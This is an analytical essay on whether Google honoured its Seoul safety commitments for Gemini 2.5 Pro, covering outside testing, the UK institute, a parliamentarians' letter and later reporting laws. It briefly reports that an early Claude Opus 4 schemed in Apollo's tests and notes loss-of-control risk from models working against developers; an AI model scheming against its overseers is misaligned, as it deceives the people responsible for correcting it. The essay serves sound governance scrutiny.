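The timing of the outside tests matters most for chemical weapons, because Google left open-ended assessment in that area to its outside testers. If they had not examined Gemini 2.5 Pro by 28 April, Google judged the model below the critical level for weapons when nobody had tested it on chemistry with anything more probing than multiple-choice questions.

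### What "tested by the UK institute" can mean

According to Google, the institute did not test the March model before its release. Testing a model before release can let the institute warn the developer of a danger before the public encounters it.

Testing after a release is still useful because the institute can find ways around the model's safeguards for the company to fix, and can tell the government what the public now has access to. But after 25 March the institute, like any developer, could have used Gemini 2.5 Pro without Google's help. Google's sharing therefore added something only if it included deeper access, higher limits or technical help, and TIME does not report whether it did.

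The most demanding meaning is that the results could have changed the decision to release. Testing beforehand does not guarantee this, because a report delivered on launch day comes too late to change much. Apollo, by contrast, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it while Anthropic could still act on the advice. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one in tests where nobody urged the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Apollo does not say that its advice caused the improvement, and it remains unsure whether the advice was too cautious.

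The British institute had no such opportunity before 25 March. It might have influenced the releases in May or June, but Google has not said when the institute reported, what it found or whether Google changed anything as a result. The June report probably does not cover the institute's work, because a government body is neither a civil society group nor a commercial organisation.

### "Gemini 2.5 is no exception"

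In August, Google told both TIME and Nolan that its models go through rigorous safety checks as part of their development, including some by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Many readers would take this to mean that outsiders had tested the model before its public release, but the statement can be true even if none had.

The statement contains no date, and Google kept developing the model long after the public could use it. Google had called the March release experimental and issued two more versions before general availability, so tests in May could count as "development". "Gemini 2.5" is also the name of a family of models, and the statement would be accurate if the institute had tested any version of 2.5 Pro before 29 August. It cannot mean that outsiders had checked every model in the family before release, because Google wrote in June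 that its outside testing programme had not yet covered the smaller Flash models, one of which became generally available that month.

TIME reported in the same article that the institute had received the model after the release. Nolan's Fortune article includes the statement but not that fact, so its readers could easily have thought the institute received the model before the release.

Probably no outside group did substantial safety testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, though Google has said so only about the institute. The spokesperson's statement in April described internal tests, the first card had nothing on outside testers, and Apollo seems to have started later. The institute's lack of advance access does not by itself rule out other testers, because a company can hire a contractor more quickly than it can arrange tests with a government.

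### What the two governments have said

The British government has not confirmed even the later testing in any of its main public answers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the institute had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers about their safety frameworks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She did not say whether it had tested the model. In the House of Lords that month, a member raised the missing model card. A minister answered that the institute was busy testing companies' models but did not mention Gemini, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

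Later answers were also general. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute evaluates models "both pre and post deployment" and had tested more than 30 by October 2025. When the institute expanded its partnership with Google that December, UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentioned joint "frontier model testing" but named no model. The institute does not appear to have published any results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the public has only Google's word that the institute tested it.

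Even less is known about the American institute. Nolan and Kahn had also asked about it, but the answer that TIME reported in August doesn't mention it. Google may never have given it the model. This gap is notable because the American government is Google's home government under the Seoul text.

### Reasons for not naming testers

Neither Fortune nor TIME reports why Google stayed silent in April, but a company can have good reasons to. People who test a model's knowledge of weapons may not want attention from those who would misuse that knowledge. Contracts can require secrecy, and confirming that a tester has a model can reveal an unannounced product. The British government takes a similar view. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute had access to, citing "commercial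 and security sensitivities". Naming a tester can also suggest that it endorses the model. Apollo found that people sometimes misunderstood its advice on Opus 4, even with the text in front of them.

Most of these reasons apply to the details of the tests or to the time before a release. By April, Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly known, and Google could have confirmed or denied that a government institute had tested it without revealing anything about weapons. OpenAI regularly summarizes outside assessments in its system cards and lets assessors publish more after it has reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. Google later named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode on Google DeepMind's website (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*), which suggests that secrecy about them had not been essential.

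Evaluators' names also help readers decide how much weight to give a result. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this point about a US government scheme with undisclosed evaluators, arguing that nobody could know whether they were capable of the work. A finding that a model is too vague to help build a chemical weapon means much more from experienced weapons specialists than from a general consultancy, and readers of Google's June summary could not tell which kind of group had produced it.

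A simpler explanation for the silence in April may be that the institute had not yet received the model when Nolan and Kahn asked. The accurate answer, "not yet", would then have been awkward for Google in an article about its missing safety report.

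## The parliamentarians' letter and whether a commitment was broken

Google had still not said who outside the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. PauseAI had announced more than 100 participants, and PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls the event the group's biggest protest up to then. PauseAI ultimately wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI until companies can ensure that it is safe, but at the protest it asked only that Google "honour the promises they've already made".

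PauseAI was worried about the precedent. It argued that if a company could ignore its promises while the risks were low, nobody could hold it to them once the risks were high. It did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a catastrophic danger, and it wrote that current models could not cause mass destruction. The argument about precedent works only if Google broke a promise, so the exact wording of the commitments matters more here than in a general complaint about secrecy.

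### From the protest to the letter

On 2 July, two days after the protest, a member of Parliament asked the government about Google's compliance. Feryal Clark, a minister, replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament. She also welcomed the priority that Google's recently published framework gave to deception by AI models, and Google's plans to publish safety cases. She did not say whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the point in dispute, since nobody had accused Google of failing to publish a framework.

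PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, and PauseAI UK published it as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

The letter had 60 signatories at publication, and PauseAI UK's page now lists 63. The press called them UK parliamentarians, which is correct only if the term includes members of the devolved legislatures. Thirty-six of the 63 sit at Westminster, comprising 14 of the 650 MPs and 22 members of the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 sit in the devolved legislatures, ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. PauseAI later wrote that the signatories came from more than ten parties.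 Four civil society organisations also supported the letter. The best-known signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

The breadth of support is impressive, but the signatories had not investigated the matter themselves. The letter's three demands match, word for word, those PauseAI had published for the protest. The letter is therefore evidence that politicians of many parties found PauseAI's case convincing. Whether that case is correct depends on the Seoul text and the facts.

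### The charge and the demands

The parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a "troubling breach of trust". They wrote that no safety report accompanied the release, that only a "minimal" model card appeared a month later, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies took part in testing.

The second point is inaccurate. Google published the minimal card after 22 days and by the five-week mark had replaced it with a 17-page edition containing the results for dangerous capabilities. The parliamentarians mentioned neither that edition nor the June technical report. Their complaint that the card lacked substantive detail about outside tests is fair for both editions, but less so for the June report, in which Google described the outside groups' work without naming the groups.

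They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. publish a specific timetable for safety reports on all future models;
3. state for each release which government agencies and independent third parties take part in testing, and exactly when they test.

These are sensible requests, but they go further than the promises Google had already made. The Seoul text does not define deployment, set a timetable for reports, or require companies to name their testers or date their work. If the letter's signatories had thought Seoul set a deadline, they would have had little need to ask for one. The second demand is also milder than it looks, because Google could have met it with a slow but specific timetable.

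### The replies

Google's spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling the Seoul commitments, and told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting processes, which the spokesperson called transparent. Neither reporter quotes any argument about the clauses or reports a definition of deployment or a timetable. Google did meet part of the third demand by naming four outside testers to TIME. TIME had seen the letter before publication, so the letter probably helped prompt that answer.

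MPs had a chance to question Google directly a year later. The 13 October 2026 agenda for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed Owen Larter, a senior director at Google DeepMind, as a witness alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" and counted the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the British system. These findings concern British policy rather than Google, but they fit the events of March 2025 well.

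The government has mostly left compliance to the companies. Peter Kyle, the science secretary when the letter appeared, said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. Labour's manifesto that year promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced such legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). Miller concluded in 2025 that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that Britain needed regulation instead.

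### How closely the letter follows the Seoul text

The parliamentarians cited paragraph VIII as the commitment to the transparency missing at the release, but that paragraph concerns only the role of outsiders. The missing safety report falls under paragraph VII and the best-practices pledge, and the duty to look for dangers before deployment falls under paragraph I. The letter's summary of the commitments is also imprecise in other places.

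| In the letter | In the UK government's published text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Conducting safety tests" before deploying models | Paragraph I: "Assess the risks", including before deploying | Tests are one input to a risk assessment, which also covers context and safeguards |
| Input from independent evaluators "as appropriate" | Paragraph I: assessments "should" consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" | The letter omits "should" and the internal evaluations |
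| "Public transparency" into testing processes | Paragraph VII: public transparency on carrying out paragraphs I–VI | The real duty is wider, but has exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets |
| Disclosing "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Paragraph VIII: explain the same | Nothing important |

PauseAI's background document for the letter has a similar fault. It quotes the sentence on evaluations with an ellipsis in place of the words "internal and", so the sentence seems to cover only outside evaluations. It also concludes that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its report almost a month late, although paragraph I does not require Google to publish anything.

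These slips make the charge easier to deny. Google could truthfully say that paragraph VIII never required a safety report on release day. A more careful letter would have accused Google of breaking paragraph VII by not showing that it had carried out paragraph I, and of breaking paragraph VIII by not explaining the role of governments.

Whether Google broke a commitment also depends on how strictly one reads the text. On a strict reading, a company must do only what the words require, while on a reading by purpose it must do whatever makes the promise useful to the people it was made to. There is a case for the strict reading, since sixteen companies accepted this wording and could reasonably expect critics to apply it as written. But no court will ever interpret these clauses, and the companies signed them to reassure a public that was never going to study their wording, so the purpose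 deserves at least as much weight. Google broke none of the disputed clauses outright on the strict reading, but on the reading by purpose it broke paragraphs VII and VIII, carried out the reporting pledge late and may have fallen short of paragraph I.

### The reporting pledge

The best-practices pledge is to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Read strictly, it requires only that such a report exist. The first card met that requirement, at least in form, four months before the parliamentarians wrote their letter.

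If the pledge is read for its purpose, it also required Google to publish promptly. Under contract law, when an agreement sets no date, each side must usually perform within a reasonable time. The same rule suits the Seoul commitments, though they are not a contract. What counts as reasonable depends on how much work was left. On 25 March Google already had its benchmark scores and, by its own account, had finished its routine safety tests, so it could have written most of that first, thin card by then.

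By this standard 22 days was too long, but it was not extraordinary. TIME notes that OpenAI also took 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research that February. Google was about three weeks late in reporting what it largely knew, which is a lesser fault than the letter's phrase "failure to honour" suggests.

### Paragraph I: assessing the risks before deployment

Google had deployed the model by 25 March by any sensible definition, so paragraph I required it to have assessed the risks by then. The paragraph does not specify what counts as an assessment. A company could run new tests, but it could also reason from tests of an earlier model if it did so before the release and considered the new model's capabilities, likely uses and safeguards.

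Google says it did both. If its statement to Fortune about pre-release tests and its account of the Gemini 2.0 results are true, it met paragraph I in the strict sense, even if it ran the dangerous-capability tests afterwards. The public has only Google's word for this, but nobody has produced evidence that the statements are false.

An interview with Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, makes this account more believable. Shah spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin on 4 December 2025 and stressed that he was speaking for himself. He said that before any launch Google tests whether a model is inclined to do harm, for example by helping someone write a suicide note, and that bad enough results would stop the launch. For dangerous capabilities, he defended relying on earlier tests and a safety margin, which he said had been the framework's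 approach from its first version. Shah was not discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but if he is right about the general practice, Google may have released the model before finishing the framework tests without thinking it was skipping anything.

It is harder to say whether this satisfied the purpose of paragraph I, which is to find dangers while a company can still hold a model back. The inference from Gemini 2.0 was correct about the critical capability levels, by Google's assessment, but it could not reveal the cyber alert. Paragraph II somewhat supports the critics, because it commits companies to assess whether a model has breached their risk thresholds, "including monitoring how close" it is to doing so. An assessment that could not show how close Gemini 2.5 Pro was to those thresholds would be a poor way to carry out the two paragraphs together. If Google learned of the alert only after the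 release, which is somewhat more likely than not, it fell short of the purpose of paragraph I. Dated test records could show that Google learned of it earlier.

The complaint about outside evaluations is weaker. Paragraph I only says that assessments "should" consider outside results, and if none existed before 25 March, Google had none to consider. The clause is arguably badly drafted, because a company can avoid the duty by not asking anyone to test its models.

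### Paragraph VII: showing how the company carried out its promises

Read strictly, paragraph VII required Google to be open about how it carried out paragraphs I to VI, but set no deadline or level of detail. Google's framework, model cards and technical report meet most of that duty, and a company that meant to hide its approach would not have published this much.

Google's failure to make clear whether it had assessed the model's risks before deployment is more serious than the delay. Paragraph I includes a duty to make that assessment, so openness about carrying it out should include saying whether Google had done so for this model, and on what basis. Google's changing wording left this unclear, and it dated none of the tests in its cards or technical report. The exceptions in paragraph VII can hardly cover this omission, because the date of a hacking test would not help a hacker and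 it is difficult to see what a competitor would gain from it.

On a strict reading, paragraph VII requires transparency in general and leaves the amount to the company, so Google probably complied. But the paragraph appears under a heading about making companies' approaches "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", and outsiders need transparency mainly to check whether a company does what it has promised. Nothing Google published on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the months after the release showed whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before the public got it. Google therefore broke paragraph VII if one reads it by its purpose. The letter concentrates on the late report, but the missing test dates are better evidence of a breach, because the uncertainty about the tests continued after the delay ended in April.

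### Paragraph VIII: explaining the role of outsiders

PauseAI uses its strongest language about paragraph VIII, which it says Google "explicitly violated" by not stating whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked.

"Explicitly" is too strong. The clause refers to a company's "AI models and systems" in the plural, so a general description of how outsiders take part might satisfy it without a separate statement on each model. The clause also sets no deadline, so a strict reader could say that Google gave its explanation in stages, in April, June and August.

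In this clause, companies also promised to explain how outsiders help judge whether the safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The parliamentarians raised only the testing of models, although an outside check on whether Google followed its framework would have answered many of their questions about dates.

Judged by the purpose of the commitments, the case against Google is good. Governments matter most here, because two of them announced the commitments and because government institutes were among the few bodies able to test a model independently. By early April, Nolan and Kahn had asked Google the exact question that paragraph VIII concerns, and Google withheld a one-sentence answer for almost five months. If the paragraph permits that delay, it is hard to say what it forbids other than never answering.

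### Whether the August answer repaired the breach

The text sets no deadline, so one can argue that an explanation in August is what Google promised. Critics who demand an explanation should accept one when it comes. After 29 August the public knew that the British institute had not tested the model before its release, which is the most important fact about the role of governments.

But Google's answer was incomplete. Google named four testers but did not explain how they took part or make clear whether the American government had received the model. It also gave the answer to a magazine, so anyone who relied on its model cards would have missed it.

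The delay also kept useful information from MPs and the model's users. When the member of Parliament asked about compliance in July, neither Google nor the minister had said publicly that Britain's own institute had received the model late. MPs could have pressed the minister much harder if they had known. For five months, users and businesses also had to decide how far to rely on the model without knowing whether anyone independent had checked it first.

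The answer also should not excuse the earlier silence, because a company could then stay silent about every model, answer only if a journalist or politician persisted, and never be in breach. The August statement ended most of Google's breach over the British government from that day on, but the silence from April until then was still incompatible with the purpose of the clause.

### Whether the complaint was worth making

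Some people who work on AI safety doubted the letter for other reasons. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on their safety practices. After TIME's article appeared, he objected that Google had promised at Seoul to report on its models but had not promised to do so when it deployed them, and that the same was true of the White House commitments. He thought Google might have broken paragraph I instead, depending on what "assess the risks" means and on facts he did not have.

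Defenders of the letter answered that a promise to inform people naturally means informing them in time. On this view, a company that knows how the public will understand its promise cannot later defend itself by citing the literal wording. The argument is persuasive for a promise made to reassure the public, but less so for the governments that announced the commitments, because they could see that the text set no deadline for these reports.

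The defenders also said Google could have avoided the problem by stating its own timetable, such as a report within two months of each release or tests of its strongest model every four months. This seems right, and it is close to the letter's second demand. A timetable would have constrained Google very little and given critics a definite standard to apply.

A report on release day might not even be desirable, because a company that has to publish then may rush its tests, and its safety staff may neglect more important work. One suggestion in the exchange was to allow a month after the release. Google would then have had until 25 April, so the first card would have been on time and the results for dangerous capabilities three days late.

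Shah made a related argument in his interview with Wiblin. He said companies keep launch schedules as short as they can, so a rule that ties tests to launches encourages them to favor tests that are quick to run. He thought the benefit of such a rule was too small to justify this drawback. The drawback is real, but Google accepted some of it when it promised at Seoul to assess risks before deployment. A company can also delay a launch to allow more time for testing. Bishop Croft made a similar point to TIME when he asked how much of Google's investment went into public safety and how much into computing power.

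Some of the letter's defenders were mainly concerned that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and that outsiders had not tested it at all. They took the late report as a sign of both. This accusation is more serious than the one in PauseAI's background document and fits paragraph I much better. It is also harder to prove, since the report's lateness is on record but the dates of the tests are not.

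Stein-Perlman objected more broadly that public release is the wrong moment to focus on, since most of the risk comes from the use of models inside the companies. Shah agrees about loss of control, because a model that works against its developer can do more damage where it has extensive permissions. But the one alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off was for helping people carry out cyberattacks, where public access matters a great deal. The defenders replied that Google had made promises about public releases, and that reporting on those was better than no reporting.

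He also considered Google at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind. That ranking is relevant to whether the letter was fair, but not to whether Google kept its word. The letter's defenders said it singled Google out because the company's AI division is in London, within reach of British politicians, and because Google had a better reputation to lose than Meta or xAI. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a target, but they do not support the letter's statement that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards, since OpenAI had released Deep Research without a report the month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

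The defenders then pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's background document and to TIME's finding that the British institute had received the model only after its release. He apologised for having criticised the letter without reading everything, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he did not care much about these commitments. His concession carries some weight because he reads companies' safety reports closely and had at first criticised the letter. But he did not say which clause he thought Google had broken, and "not fully" could still mean that Google kept most of the commitments.

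His last remark raises the possibility that Google broke a promise of little value. Shah is sceptical of all such promises because he thinks companies can easily abandon them, and researchers' views of the best safety measures change too quickly for companies to commit to specific measures in advance. He would rather have outside evaluators with good access to a company study its practices in detail and publish what they find. The Seoul signatories left the use of such evaluators to their own discretion.

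## Later Gemini releases, rival companies and reporting duties in law

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required it to publish a safety report by a particular date. California has had such a law since January 2026. Google has since published model cards faster, but it still has not given the parliamentarians the timetable they asked for.

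### Google's main models after Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives one date for each card, the day Google published or last updated it. A card dated the day of the model's release was available that day, while a card with a later date may have had an earlier version.

| Model | First public access | Stage label | Model card | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers Google named |
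|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, for subscribers to the most expensive plan | Experimental | 1 August 2025 | In the card | Not established |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Preview | 18 November 2025 | Separate report, November 2025, day not established | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview | 19 February 2026 | In the card | Not established |
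| Gemini 4 Argon | Probably 13 October 2026; selected cyber defenders from 30 September | Not established | 13 October 2026 or earlier | Separate report, October 2026, day not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026; selected cyber defenders from 28 October | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Announced 18 November 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

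Google called Deep Think "experimental" and both Gemini 3 models "previews". By the reasoning Doshi gave in April 2025, Google could have withheld all three model cards until a production launch, but it published each card on the day the public got access to the model.

Deep Think is the closest parallel to the March release because it also set off an alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Subscribers could read this on the day they got the model, but users of Gemini 2.5 Pro waited 34 days to learn of its cyber alert. Google published the Deep Think card four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, though the press coverage and the protest may have.

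Google split its reporting on Gemini 3 Pro between two documents. It described Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) as more informative than earlier cards, and hoped the added detail on training data and intended uses would help developers. It put the full test results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report's cover gives only the month, November, so the results came at most 12 days after the release.

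Google then went more than seven months without a new flagship. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*), but Google never released it. For part of that time, Google's best-performing model was a smaller Flash model. Google DeepMind's list dates the model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, the day the model came out.

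A model card can be published on time and still be incomplete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. Shao also reports that Google released a cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. This is the kind of specialised variant that worried Bankston in 2025. Google DeepMind's list has no separate card for it, though the main 3.8 Flash card may cover it.

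Google released its strongest Gemini 4 models more cautiously. On 30 September 2026 it gave Argon only to a small group of trusted cyber defenders and planned to extend access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google was withholding the model from the public for now. The model card on the list and the safety post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) are both dated 13 October, so the wider release probably came that day.

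Carbon followed the same pattern. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model. Google first wanted feedback from vetted defenders to improve the model's guardrails, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In March 2025, by contrast, any developer could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day.

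It is unclear whether Carbon had a model card when the public got access. The latest entry on Google DeepMind's list is from 5 November, when only the defenders had access. The same is true of the cheaper model that *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 18 November.

### What became of the three demands

In April 2026, Google largely met the first demand, which was for a definition of deployment that covers any publicly accessible model. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added a glossary that defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". The definition covers general releases to the public, whatever Google calls them. Google also wrote that it assesses a new frontier model against its critical capability levels before the first external deployment. It may skip this assessment only in low-risk cases, such as a small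 private release to trusted testers, and only if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

Under this policy, Google would have to test for dangerous capabilities before a release like that of 25 March 2025, which was neither small nor private. Google can rely on an older model's results for a new version of the same model only if the model's abilities have not changed enough to undermine the earlier judgement. A new model needs its own assessment, and tests of that model are central to it.

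Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to count as a new model under the framework, which treats two versions as one model only if their abilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run. In its technical report, the Gemini Team described the 2.5 family as the first it had trained on a newer type of chip, which suggests a separate run. Google might have argued that 2.5 Pro was only a new version, since it called the model "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" in the May 2025 card.

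The new definition governs when Google tests but not when it publishes, and the framework's section on disclosure has no timetable for public reports. In that section, Google states only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* directs readers to the company's safety reports but doesn't give due dates for the next ones.

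The second demand, for a timetable, therefore remains unmet. As long as Google keeps publishing cards on release day, users get most of what a timetable would give them. But if Google published its next card three weeks after release, critics would again have to argue about what "prompt" means.

Google came closest to meeting the third demand, on outside testers, with Gemini 3 Pro. In its launch announcement, Google said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind (2025) named the three companies again in December. The parliamentarians had also asked for exact timings, which the phrase "early access" does not give.

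Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It is more than 90 pages long, compared with 17 for the April 2025 card that first gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mills also reported that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release.

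The term "pre-deployment" can be misleading without exact dates. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the outside group with the longest access to Gemini 2.5 Pro had it continuously for three to five weeks. It lists this as pre-deployment access, but the group had the preview version that Google released to the public on 6 May. The label is accurate only if the group got the preview before the public did, or if deployment begins with general availability.

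### What rival companies did

Google was not the only company to publish late or thin reports in 2025. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on Deep Research, the same time Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, TIME contrasted Deep Research with GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches, for which the company published reports on launch day.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. This is a better excuse than Google's, at least under the Seoul commitments, which apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Outsiders could check the claim by comparing benchmark scores. Still, developers who might build products with the new model had reason to want its safety results, whether or not it was the best available. In May, OpenAI opened a public web page of safety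 scores that included GPT-4.1.

OpenAI has since described its voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has worked with both to test protections against biological misuse and look for security flaws in its products.

Meta's card for Llama 4, also released in April 2025, was about as short as Google's first card, and safety experts criticised it too. The lack of detail was arguably more serious in Meta's case, because people could download the model and Meta could not withdraw their copies if someone later found a dangerous ability. Meta has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its newer model, Muse Spark. Samadi analyses it alongside reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Muse Spark had reached version 1.3 by September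 2026, and it is unclear whether each version had its own report.

TIME reported at the end of August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, released that July. But xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, nine days before the article. Either TIME missed it, or xAI put it online after that date. If the date is right and there was no earlier edition, xAI took six weeks to publish its first card, longer than Google took to publish its dangerous-capability results. By the following spring, xAI was reporting more. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, malicious use and loss of control.

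By the summer of 2025, Google's reporting had suffered more from delay than from lack of content. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry reporting as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and found no such tests for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

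### The legal rules compared

None of the rules below applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. They show what would happen if a company released a similar model in the same way after the rules took effect.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report, and when | Highest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | The public, before or at deployment | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
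| EU AI Act and code of practice | First supplying a model on the EU market, paid or free | The EU's AI Office, by the time of supply, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim report | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's rule | The public, before or at deployment | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
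| Britain | No equivalent law | Nobody | None | No bill by October 2026 |

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines "deploy", a term the Seoul commitments leave undefined. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it means to "make a frontier model available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

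Google could use that exception to defend an "experimental" release, since the purpose Doshi gave for such releases sounds like development. The exception depends on the purpose of the access, so even a release to many people could qualify.

The defence would probably fail, because feedback would have to be the primary purpose of giving the model to every user of the Gemini app, and Google had publicly given other reasons too. Most people open a chatbot to get help with their own tasks. The exception fits a contractor hired to attack the model, or Deep Think's first trusted testers, much better.

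Even if a court accepted the defence, it would not help Google after the paid preview began on 4 April, because a paid service is hard to describe as mainly a test.

The report would then have been due on 25 March or, at the latest, 4 April, so Google's first card would have been 22 or 12 days late. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the rule as requiring publication before deployment, though the statute also allows a developer to publish at the time of deployment.

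The first card would not have met the requirements anyway. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of third parties. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all this. Google's first card did not, so the company would have been in breach for at least 34 days, until the second edition came out, or at least 24 days if the duty began with the paid preview.

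The law requires reporting on catastrophic risk, which Google left until last. *California SB 53* (2025), as published by ETO AGORA, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to damage of more than $1 billion. A tool for major cyberattacks could reach that level. Google would not have to publish most of the safety figures in its first card, because they cover matters such as the tone of a chatbot's refusals, which could not cause harm on that scale.

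Google might have complied without running new tests. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework, and Google's framework of February 2025 did not require it to test every model. Google might have reported that it expected Gemini 2.5 Pro to be safe because Gemini 2.0 had been. Such a report would still have been valuable, because the public would have known on the first day what Google was relying on. Under the 2026 framework, the same report would expose Google to a penalty, since SB 53 also punishes large developers that do not follow their own frameworks.

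The duty applies again when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. The statute doesn't define the phrase, but the 6 May preview might qualify because of its significant gains in coding. Google updated the model card three days after releasing that version.

Even hypothetically, the law might not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. It applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and Google has not published the figure for this model. The penalty is also small for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. The attorney general could seek a separate penalty for each violation, but bad publicity would probably still matter more to Google than the fine.

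SB 53 might have changed what Google said as well as when it published. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they handle catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under such a rule, Google would have had more reason to give the date of the outside testing whenever it said that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

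### The European Union

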